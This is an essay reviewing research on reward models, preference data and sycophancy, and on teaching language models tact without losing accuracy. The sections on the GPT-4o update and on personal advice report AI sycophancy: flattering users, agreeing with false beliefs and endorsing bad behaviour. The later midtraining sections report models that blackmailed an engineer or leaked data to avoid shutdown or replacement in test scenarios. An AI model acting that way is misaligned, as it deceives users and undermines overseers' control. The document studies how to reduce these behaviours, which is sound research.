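Readers can see what went wrong in the outputs they read, but they can't easily tell what the reward model would do in other cases. A written description of its preferences would help. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) compressed preference data into a list of principles, then tested them with AI annotators.

OpenAI researchers applied a similar idea to reward models themselves. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, introduced a method called ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. It searches for a rubric that makes an AI judge choose as the reward model does. The objective is to find the rubric that minimises the average, over many pairs, of:

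KL(reward model's probability of choosing the first answer, judge's probability under the rubric)

Suppose the reward model gives the first of two condolence notes a 69% chance of winning. If the judge also says 69%, the penalty is zero. It is 0.07 if the judge says 50%, and 1.0 if the judge says 10%, so a rubric loses most when it leads the judge to a confident mistake. The search repeats four steps:

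1. A language model writes candidate rubrics.
2. The judge applies each rubric to the training pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge matches the reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. A summary of what worked and what didn't goes into the language model's next prompt.

Sodhi and colleagues used ARGO on two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubrics differed in revealing ways:

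| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Comes first | Relevance, then usable content such as code, lists and plans | The exact answer requested, at a proportionate length |
| Accuracy | Matters, but concrete content counts for a lot "even if minor inaccuracies" | Near the top, with penalties for invented details and for claiming to have sent an email |
| Doubt | Accepts the user's premise and confirms it confidently | Asks one clarifying question if it really needs to |
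| Extras | Welcomes unrequested suggestions | Penalises menus of options and tips that crowd out the answer |

A policy trained heavily on the first group's scores could become flattering and confidently wrong, like the GPT-4o update that the next section discusses. The two groups also saw different requests and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their tastes.

For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% agreement on unseen pairs, while rubrics trained on the users' raw choices reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in individual choices. That is plausible, but a reward model also adds its own biases to the labels, and a rubric can capture those just as easily. The higher figure shows that a reward model's preferences are easier to describe in a rubric than those of many users, but it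 is weak evidence of which rubric is closer to what users want.

At 76% agreement, the judge and the reward model still disagree on about a quarter of the pairs, and the rubric doesn't explain the reward model's choices on those. The agreement also comes partly from the judge's own taste rather than the written rubric, as in Spangher's study. Early rubrics for the experts had many caps and overrides, such as a maximum overall score for any answer with an invented citation. Later rubrics dropped most of these and left more to the judge, and the judge then agreed with the reward model more often.

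ARGO was still good at finding a blind spot in OpenAI's reward model for web pages. The recovered rubrics put most weight on content, layout and typography, and less on whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model chose the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken, because it had learned from people's comparisons of how pages looked. The remedy is a separate test of the buttons, like the interaction score in the study of code aesthetics.

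### Describing the judgements themselves

A developer can look for problems before training any reward model. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the preference data directly, without requiring anyone to guess in advance which features matter.

Their method turns each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one list from the other to capture how the answers differ. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rebuild its input from only a few active features, reduces each difference to about four features out of 32. The researchers give a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong and have it name the feature, for instance "uses emojis". They drop any name that fails to predict the feature on other pairs, then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding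 length constant.

One study of seven preference datasets separates what each dataset can measure from what its raters prefer. If both responses in every pair are warm, the raters' choices can't show whether they like warmth, however many pairs there are. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 different models, they differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four deliberately diverse responses, they differed in content. A developer can check how responses differ before paying anyone to choose between them.

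The table gives some of the preferences they found:

| Dataset | What the answer did | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public voting site | Used headings, lists or bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refused the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF, a set of ratings for helpfulness and safety | Expressed uncertainty or deflected | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gave a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |
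| Reddit | Used slang or informal language | +7 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasised sustainability | −34 points |

The last row shows a cue nobody would have thought to match on. Most of these raters were politically centrist or left-leaning, so they probably had nothing against the environment. The subject wasn't relevant to what they had asked. A reward model could easily learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. Similarly, the raters in HH-RLHF may have disliked needless hedging, but a model could learn from them never to admit doubt.

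The datasets also contradict each other. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the three to get more data may end up with a reward model that neither rewards nor penalizes jokes consistently. Even within Community Alignment, raters overall strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

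These descriptions are incomplete. The named features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they captured roughly two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. When raters had explained their choice, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The features are also only known to be correlated with people's choices. Answers with lists may win because people like lists or because those answers were better organised.

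### Whether editing the description works

Once a developer has found an unwanted preference and put it into words, they can try to remove it, as Movva and colleagues did by changing the data. On LMArena, the dislike of refusals came largely from pairs in which one answer properly refused a toxic request and the other complied. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing scores 25%. The model still failed more than half the test, but it showed no clear loss in mathematics or instruction following.

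Wojtowicz and colleagues let people edit the description. They ask a language model for reasons to choose each option in a set of pairs, then condense the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions. For each dimension, they find the corresponding direction in the numbers that represent the options. Someone who picks *The Color Purple* over *Meet the Spartans* might read that she loves emotional depth. If she picked it for the director, she can change "love" to "indifferent". The correction shifts the model's estimate of her preferences, but the estimate must still fit her choices.

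They tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each of whom made 20 choices. The first row below compares the named dimensions with the same number of random ones. The other two rows show what people's edits added to the named dimensions.

| What the model used | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and named dimensions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| The same, and people could keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
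| The same, and people could set each inference on a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are changes in how often the model correctly predicted choices it hadn't seen. The first row compares the named dimensions with random ones, which are a weak baseline. Compared with the ten dimensions that best summarise how the options vary, the named ones did better on dilemmas and about equally well on films, so using readable names didn't reduce accuracy. Edits helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

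So editing can change a preference model in the intended direction, but not reliably. People also couldn't tell when it had worked. With films, they clearly preferred the summary that included their keep-or-remove edits, although those edits hadn't improved the predictions. A developer therefore learns rather little when users say that a description of their taste sounds right, which is consistent with what Nisbett and Wilson found with shoppers.

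The method may also work less well on writing. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried it on answers from language models, without participants. The fifteen dimensions, which included conciseness, structure and emotional resonance, covered only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% to 17% for films, wines and dilemmas.

None of these studies trained a policy on the edited preferences, so it remains unproven that editing the criteria leads to better writing or more tactful replies. Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of ARGO. There are good reasons for doubt. If a developer deletes "confident tone" from a rubric, the judge may still reward confidence under "helpfulness". Replacing the reward model with a judge and an edited rubric also loses whatever the rubric failed to capture, which for fiction could be a large part of what readers like. Swapping labels avoids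 that loss, but the policy may still find another cue that the new reward model rewards too highly.

A proper test would train three policies from the same starting model, one on the original reward model, one on a judge with the recovered rubric, and one on a judge with the edited rubric. The test needs the second policy because switching from the reward model to a judge could change the policy even if the edit did nothing. People would then compare the policies' outputs blind, and someone would count how often the unwanted behaviour still appeared.

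## Teaching tact without losing accuracy

An unwanted preference is hardest to remove when it closely resembles a wanted one. People like considerate replies, but they also like to hear that they are right, so their choices can teach a model both tact and *sycophancy*. Sycophancy means telling people what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. To avoid sycophancy, a developer has to treat tact as a set of aims that sometimes conflict.

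### Competing aims

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson described politeness as a way of protecting another person's *face*, their standing or public self-image. People want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. Speakers soften criticism because it threatens the first wish, and requests because they threaten the second. A colleague who tells a bereaved coworker "I'll run Thursday's meeting" spares her from having to ask.

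Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. A speaker wants to be informative and to be kind, and gives each aim a weight:

score of a remark = weight on information × information + weight on kindness × kindness

Suppose Bob asks Ann about his poem, which she thinks is terrible. With invented numbers, two possible answers might compare like this:

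| Ann's answer | Information | Kindness | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It was terrible" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| "It wasn't amazing" | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The blunt answer is better for Ann if her weight on information is above 0.625. Below that, she cares enough about kindness that the softer answer is better.

In the full model, information depends on how likely Bob is to guess Ann's real opinion from her answer, and kindness depends on how good an opinion he would infer. A third aim is to appear both honest and kind. People in the model can choose a lower-scoring answer. Between two answers of the same length, the chance of choosing each follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

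Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people. Each read twelve scenarios like Bob's, with Ann's true opinion shown as zero to three hearts, and chose what she would say if she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants formed her answer by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with one of four adjectives. When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, people often chose answers like "It wasn't terrible". Only the version of the model with all three aims predicted this strong preference. It also gave the whole set of answers a probability at least 50,000 times as high as the next best version did.

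When people were trying to be both informative and kind, the fitted weights were 0.36 for information, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for how the speaker comes across. Much of what looks like kindness in these answers may therefore be concern for appearances.

"It wasn't terrible" is close to a lie when the poem deserves no hearts. But the participants had only eight phrases to choose from, and *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of this kind have mostly dealt with such short lists. In real life, Ann could say, "Most of it didn't work for me, but I could see the harbour." If that scores 0.8 for information and 0.6 for kindness, its total (0.74 or 0.68, depending on the weights) beats both other answers under either set of weights. A developer should therefore try to train AI models to find answers like this, as well as deciding how to weigh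 honesty against kindness.

### The weights inside language models

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fitted Yoon's model to AI systems. They gave the systems the same kind of scenario, with ratings from one to five stars and the same eight phrases. Versions that reasoned before answering generally leaned more towards appearing informative than versions that didn't.

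Instructions to be informative or kind moved the weights in the expected direction, but much further than they do in people. When Murthy and colleagues told systems to make the listener feel good, the weight on appearances rose, the weight on information fell, and the systems favored appearing kind over appearing informative. They had proposed this combination as a signature of sycophancy. That is plausible, but they produced it by asking for flattery and haven't yet tested it on models trained to be sycophantic.

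They also tracked how much weight two small open models gave to values such as kindness while training them on two preference datasets with two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Still, the human ratings in HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than did a synthetic dataset aimed at truthfulness and following instructions. A developer could use such measurements to notice early that a model is drifting towards flattery. But the measurements come from multiple-choice questions about subjects such as cakes and poems, so a model might behave differently in a long conversation with someone who is upset.

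### Does training for warmth cause mistakes?

Developers often want a model to sound warmer without changing what it tells people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, tests whether this is possible. They released the study in 2025, and *Nature* published the final version in April 2026.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and facts. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, ranging from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to GPT-4o. They then tested the original and warm versions on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, sometimes adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

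| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, an emotion and a wrong belief | 12.1 points |

The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. Still, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task, so even a 7-point rise is large. In the paper's example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

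Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't simply become less capable. They wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 7.0. In the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Prompting models to be warm also caused errors, but less consistently.

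This is good evidence that the warm rewriting caused the damage, but it shows less clearly that warmth itself did, because the rewriting may also have softened some of the content. The researchers checked a sample of 50 rewritten messages against the originals, which could easily miss a problem that affects a few replies in a hundred.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the conclusion. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and added a version with the original replies unchanged, a control that the first study lacked. Training on these plain replies also made models worse at many tasks. On the four kinds of question that Ibrahim used, models trained on the warm replies did at least as well as those trained on the plain ones in 8 of 12 comparisons, and were never more than 4 points worse. Shi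 and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

That explanation doesn't account for Ibrahim's cold models, which were trained on the same chats and stayed accurate. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, so damage from the data may have hidden a smaller effect of tone. Their sycophancy test had little room to show an increase, because the models already agreed with the user more than 93% of the time before the extra training. Together, the two studies suggest that training for warmth can make a model less accurate, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the data.

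Shi and colleagues also tried matching the tone to the task, using a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples. The tone was direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm for resisting false beliefs, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three models trained this way were more honest than models trained to be warm everywhere. But they still agreed with the user more than 90% of the time on the sycophancy test. The models were small, and the researchers assigned tones by dataset rather than by message, though someone in tears over a mathematics problem needs both a correct solution and some sympathy.

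### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

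The arithmetic is the same as for Ann's answers. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With equal weights, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either reply. (These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

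In OpenAI's usual tests before release, the update did well on automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

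The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The testers' unease was the kind of tacit knowledge that evaluations leave out. They could tell something was wrong before anyone had a measure for it. OpenAI now says that it will block a release over such concerns even when the numbers look good, and that it will test for sycophancy, which should catch the same fault if it returns. The company will still depend on people who notice that a model feels off, and on managers who listen to them, to catch faults that nobody has named yet.

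### Flattery in personal advice

A model can be sycophantic without getting a fact wrong. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a set of tests by Myra Cheng and colleagues, measures *social sycophancy*, which it defines as protecting the user's face too much. A model can do this by endorsing bad behaviour or withholding a correction the user needs. Some of the tests use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. One of these tests presents the same quarrel from each side. A model that clears both people of blame must be flattering at least one of them, so the test doesn't depend on deciding who was right.

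Cheng and colleagues also found that preference datasets implicitly reward social sycophancy, which makes sense if the person choosing between replies is the one being flattered. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a 2026 study in *Science*, which found that chatbots were on average 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's point of view. Participants who received flattering advice about a conflict became less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right, yet they preferred the flattering models. Recipients may be the best judges of whether a reply felt kind and still misjudge whether it helped.

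Sycophancy can also come from fine-tuning on example replies, not just from preference data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. On Cheng's tests of personal advice, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to 75–84% after fine-tuning on example replies. Preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. Across three sets of tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

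A developer who cleans up only the preference pairs will therefore probably miss much of the sycophancy, because the model has already learned it from the demonstrations. But none of the three models was trained by reinforcement learning on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this result doesn't rule out those ratings, which OpenAI blamed, as a cause. Different kinds of sycophancy also developed differently. The models abandoned correct answers when a user objected most often after pretraining, and did so less often with fine-tuning.

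### Honest but cold

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to put accuracy first. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, found that this works but often makes models cold. They also argue that some tests encourage this coldness. Cheng's test, for example, can count a model as sycophantic for acknowledging someone's feelings, even if it then disagrees with the person.

The researchers' own test scores sycophancy separately from what they call *calibrated validation*. Suppose a team lead is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline, and she wants help with a complaint saying the delay was deliberate, though there is no evidence that it was. A model fails on sycophancy if it accepts the accusation. It fails on calibrated validation if it ignores her frustration, describes her as traumatised, or insists that she send the complaint when she hasn't decided to.

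In each of the test's 500 scenarios, an AI system plays the user and sends five messages, adapting them to the replies. Another AI system judges the conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to prioritise accuracy. They also tested four of the models with instructions to be both accurate and warm. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

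| Model and instructions | Sycophantic | Cold, inaccurate about feelings, or controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accurate and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accurate and warm | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

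Asking for both accuracy and warmth made both models less sycophantic than ordinary instructions did, without making either colder. This supports the idea that better answers can serve both aims. The two aims still conflicted somewhat, since putting accuracy first reduced sycophancy further. The researchers wrote the combined instructions to fit their own scoring rules, so the instructions may work less well elsewhere. They also kept scenarios that another model had already failed, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

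The most common failure was giving in when the user insisted without offering new evidence. About 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply, so a single-message test would miss nearly all of them.

### Wording and substance

To prevent sycophancy, behaviour specifications let the model adapt its wording but not the substance of what it says, as in the Model Spec's guidance on white lies. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame it with compassion, as long as Claude doesn't mislead. In one of its examples, someone whose pet died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can say that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, rather than claim that nothing could have been done.

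A specification sets a minimum for accuracy, and the model searches for the kindest answer that meets it. Giving accuracy a large weight in a sum would still let enough kindness make up for any falsehood. If Ann's answer has to score at least 0.75 for information, "It wasn't amazing" fails, however kind it is. "It was terrible" passes, but so does the answer about the harbour, which is kinder.

The minimum has to apply to what the reader ends up believing, since true sentences can mislead. If a model praises a business plan for three paragraphs and mentions in the fourth that it counts the same income twice, many readers will conclude that the plan is sound. But leaving something out is often harmless. A condolence note can leave out the father's character without deceiving his daughter, but it can't truthfully call him devoted if he wasn't. How much directness people expect also varies between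 cultures, which a later section discusses.

### Collecting pairs that separate the two

Ordinary preference pairs can't teach this distinction reliably, because the warmer reply often differs in substance too. The developer needs pairs in which only one of them changes. Suppose a man who has had twelve job applications rejected asks whether his covering letter is ready. The letter is good, but the second paragraph names the wrong company. The developer can write four replies:

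| | Mentions the mistake | Hides the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Warm** | Twelve rejections would wear anyone down. The second paragraph names the wrong company, so fix that before you send it. The story about the night shift is worth keeping. | Twelve rejections would wear anyone down. The letter is ready to send, and the story about the night shift is worth keeping. |
| **Plain** | The second paragraph names the wrong company. Fix that before you send it. Keep the story about the night shift. | The letter is ready to send. Keep the story about the night shift. |

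Comparing the two replies in the left column teaches tact, because they give the same advice and differ only in tone. Comparing the two in either row teaches accuracy, because their tone is the same. But these comparisons don't establish which quality matters more. A reward model that gave one point for warmth and half a point for mentioning the mistake would rank all these pairs correctly, yet it would score the warm reply that hides the mistake at 1.0 and the plain reply that mentions it at 0.5. The developer therefore also has to include that pair, with the plain reply marked as better.

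Different people should label the different comparisons. Someone who has checked the letter can say which reply is accurate. People who have been in the applicant's position are better placed to choose between the two accurate replies, and they won't always choose the warmer one, because a person who asks only for a deadline usually wants just the date.

A language model can write the different versions, but somebody has to check that the substance stayed the same. For questions with a known answer, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic reply from the same reference answer, so that both would be correct. Yoon's model suggests a further check, which is to show each version to different readers and ask them what the writer thinks of the letter and what the applicant should do next. If readers of the warm version are less likely to say that the applicant should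 correct the company's name, the rewriting has changed the substance.

The warmth needs checking too. Pulipaka and colleagues have their judge imagine a reply without its warm words and ask whether it still responds to what the person shared. A reply that opens with "I'm so sorry to hear that" and continues with standard advice would fail. Automatic measures of friendly language can't be trusted to notice this. Shi and colleagues found that the one Ibrahim had used to track warmth agreed with people about which reply was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with about 80% for the best AI judge. (Ibrahim and colleagues had also asked people to confirm that their models sounded warmer.)

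Building such pairs is still necessary after removing obviously flattering examples. Pulipaka and colleagues cite *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) as evidence that models can learn sycophancy even from carefully filtered preference data. That study also found that models gave in more often when a user named a particular wrong answer than when the user only objected, so the pairs should include both kinds of pressure.

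Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether either method would preserve both qualities. Rewarding empathy without an equal check on accuracy looks risky. When Shi and colleagues did this in a single training run, the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

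Because most failures come later in a conversation, many of the pairs should start after the user has objected. If the applicant replies that his sister read the letter and thinks it's fine, the better answer is friendly and still says that the company's name is wrong. The set should also include cases in which the user is right, or the model may learn never to back down. If the applicant pastes an announcement that the company changed its name last month, the better answer withdraws the correction.

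## Testing whether the behaviour carries over to new situations

A model that has learned from such pairs to point out a wrong company name kindly will probably do the same with the next covering letter. The developer also wants it to be kind and accurate about a business plan, and to be careful with people's feelings when it sends emails itself. No set of pairs covers every situation, so the model has to extend what it learned, and the developer has to find out how far and in what way it does so.

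Suppose the developer trained a model on condolence notes. The easiest test is another condolence note, such as one to a man whose brother died in prison. A harder test is a different kind of task, such as a letter telling an applicant that someone else got the job. That letter calls for some of the same care but shares hardly any phrases with a condolence note.

A new role in which the model acts, instead of writing what someone asked for, is harder still. Robert's daughter is away for the funeral, and an assistant with access to the office email has to tell a client that her report will be late. If it explains that she is burying a father who walked out when she was six, it has been badly tactless in a task that looked like scheduling. A situation unlike those in the training data is called *out of distribution*, and success in one such situation doesn't guarantee success in another that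 differs more from the training data. Tong's citation judge kept only a third to a half of its improvement even between academic fields.

### One set of examples, two lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can learn different things from identical examples. They fine-tuned two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Like the pupil's first few hundred even numbers, these chats fit several rules. The preferences could come from someone who values cheap, widely available things, from a patriotic American, or from someone who just likes cream cheese.

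Each copy had first gone through *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, on different documents. One copy's documents discussed a behaviour specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's discussed one that explained them by American values. The researchers then asked both models about subjects that the cheese chats never mentioned. The model trained on the affordability documents preferred more affordable art, transport and clothes, and the other took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Models that trained on the same documents but were then fine-tuned on ordinary chats instead of the cheese chats showed these values less.

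The team then used the method on a more serious problem. In the test, a model running a company's email finds out that it may be replaced, and it can prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The example conversations were single exchanges without tools, so both the task and the role were new to the model. The documents were about a specification that covered, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The table shows how often two models misbehaved.

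| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Example conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and example conversations | 5% | 7% |

Combining the documents and the examples worked much better than using either alone. But the advantage may shrink as the number of examples grows. With up to 80,000 example conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero without any documents. By then the test was too easy to show whether the documents still helped.

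Li and colleagues also used the method to test whether it is better to explain rules or to write more of them, a question that divides Anthropic and OpenAI. They wrote three specifications around the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons behind them, and the third added enough subrules to match the second in length. Adding either reasons or subrules reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

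Reasons did better than subrules at preventing one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. So the experiment gives some support to Anthropic's preference for explanation, but it is stronger evidence against short lists of bare rules than against detailed ones. (The researchers were all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme.)

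### Right answers are not enough

A set of examples can show the right conduct every time and still teach a model little. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the training in harmless behaviour for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. But in fictional test scenarios where Claude 4 could act by itself, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

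The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests, and kept only answers in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these answers reduced its misconduct from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. They again kept only answers that showed good conduct, but more of these discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the temptation. Training on the new answers reduced misconduct to about 3%.

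Another experiment trained the model on conversations quite unlike the tests. In these, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some oversight asks the model what to do. The model has nothing at stake and only gives advice. Training on three million tokens (words or fragments of words) of these conversations reduced misconduct to about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

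The advice had to be very good, though. To make each example, Claude drafted and revised a user's request, answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Skipping the revision of the request made no clear difference. Skipping the rewrite of the answer raised misconduct to 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, even though the first answers were probably acceptable advice.

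Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone. That is the most natural reading of their results. However, rewriting an answer can improve it in several ways at once, and the experiment didn't separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of better advice.

Developers can't learn much from a test score if they trained the model on something close to the test. Models trained on test-like scenarios did well on the tests but no better in a broader audit that used different situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audit overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on test-like scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

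Small changes to the training format also helped. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to ordinary chat training. None of the tasks needed the tools, but the models improved somewhat faster on the tests in which they acted alone.

### Where documents failed

Other attempts to teach conduct through documents have gone less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose well in dilemmas, and another on documents about systems that choose badly. The first model behaved better on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. The two mostly scored alike in more realistic chats, and when they acted as agents, neither differed reliably from a model trained without such documents.

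This doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because OpenAI's documents told stories about AI systems and didn't explain a specification. The training that followed covered mathematics, code and reasoning, and included no examples of good conduct for the documents to explain.

An interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that it had spent weeks trying to get midtraining to work on Gemini 3 Flash, and that example conversations were easier to get right. Its early models got better at listing their intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Asking a model to describe tact therefore tests its knowledge, and the developer still has to check whether it writes tactfully to someone who is bereaved.

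All of these experiments measured ethical conduct, such as whether a model commits blackmail, so applying their results to taste is an inference. The inference seems reasonable in one respect, since examples of taste are ambiguous too. Twenty good condolence notes fit many different rules, as a preference for cream cheese does. But people find it harder to explain what makes a story good than what makes blackmail wrong. A developer can attach only the reasons people can give, and some of these will be mistaken, as the shoppers' reasons for choosing stockings were. A mistaken reason might carry over to new tasks as readily as a sound one.

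### Feedback that spreads too far

With style, the more familiar problem is that training carries over to situations where it shouldn't. People usually give feedback on style in short remarks, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 remarks that apply only in some situations and tested whether a model would apply each one only where it should.

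One remark was a request for code without explanation in answer to specific Python questions. It applies when a user asks for a basic queue in Python, but not when the question is whether Python or Julia is more popular, which is only superficially similar, or is about the Haitian revolution. The researchers compared the model's answers with those it gave before receiving the remark. The best possible score is 1 in the first column below and 0 in the second.

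| How the model received the remark | Followed it where it applied | Changed where it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| In the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Fine-tuning on answers revised to follow it | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The researchers' method, C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When the remark was in its prompt, the model followed it well but also changed many answers it should have left alone. C3PO reduces these unwanted changes by training on requests where the remark applies and requests where it doesn't. For the first kind, the model learns to prefer a revised answer to its original one. For the second, which includes requests that only look relevant, it trains on its own original answers.

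The experiment used a small model from 2023, and GPT-4 judged most of the answers. Current models are probably much better at recognising where a remark applies. But the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the related risk that models trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

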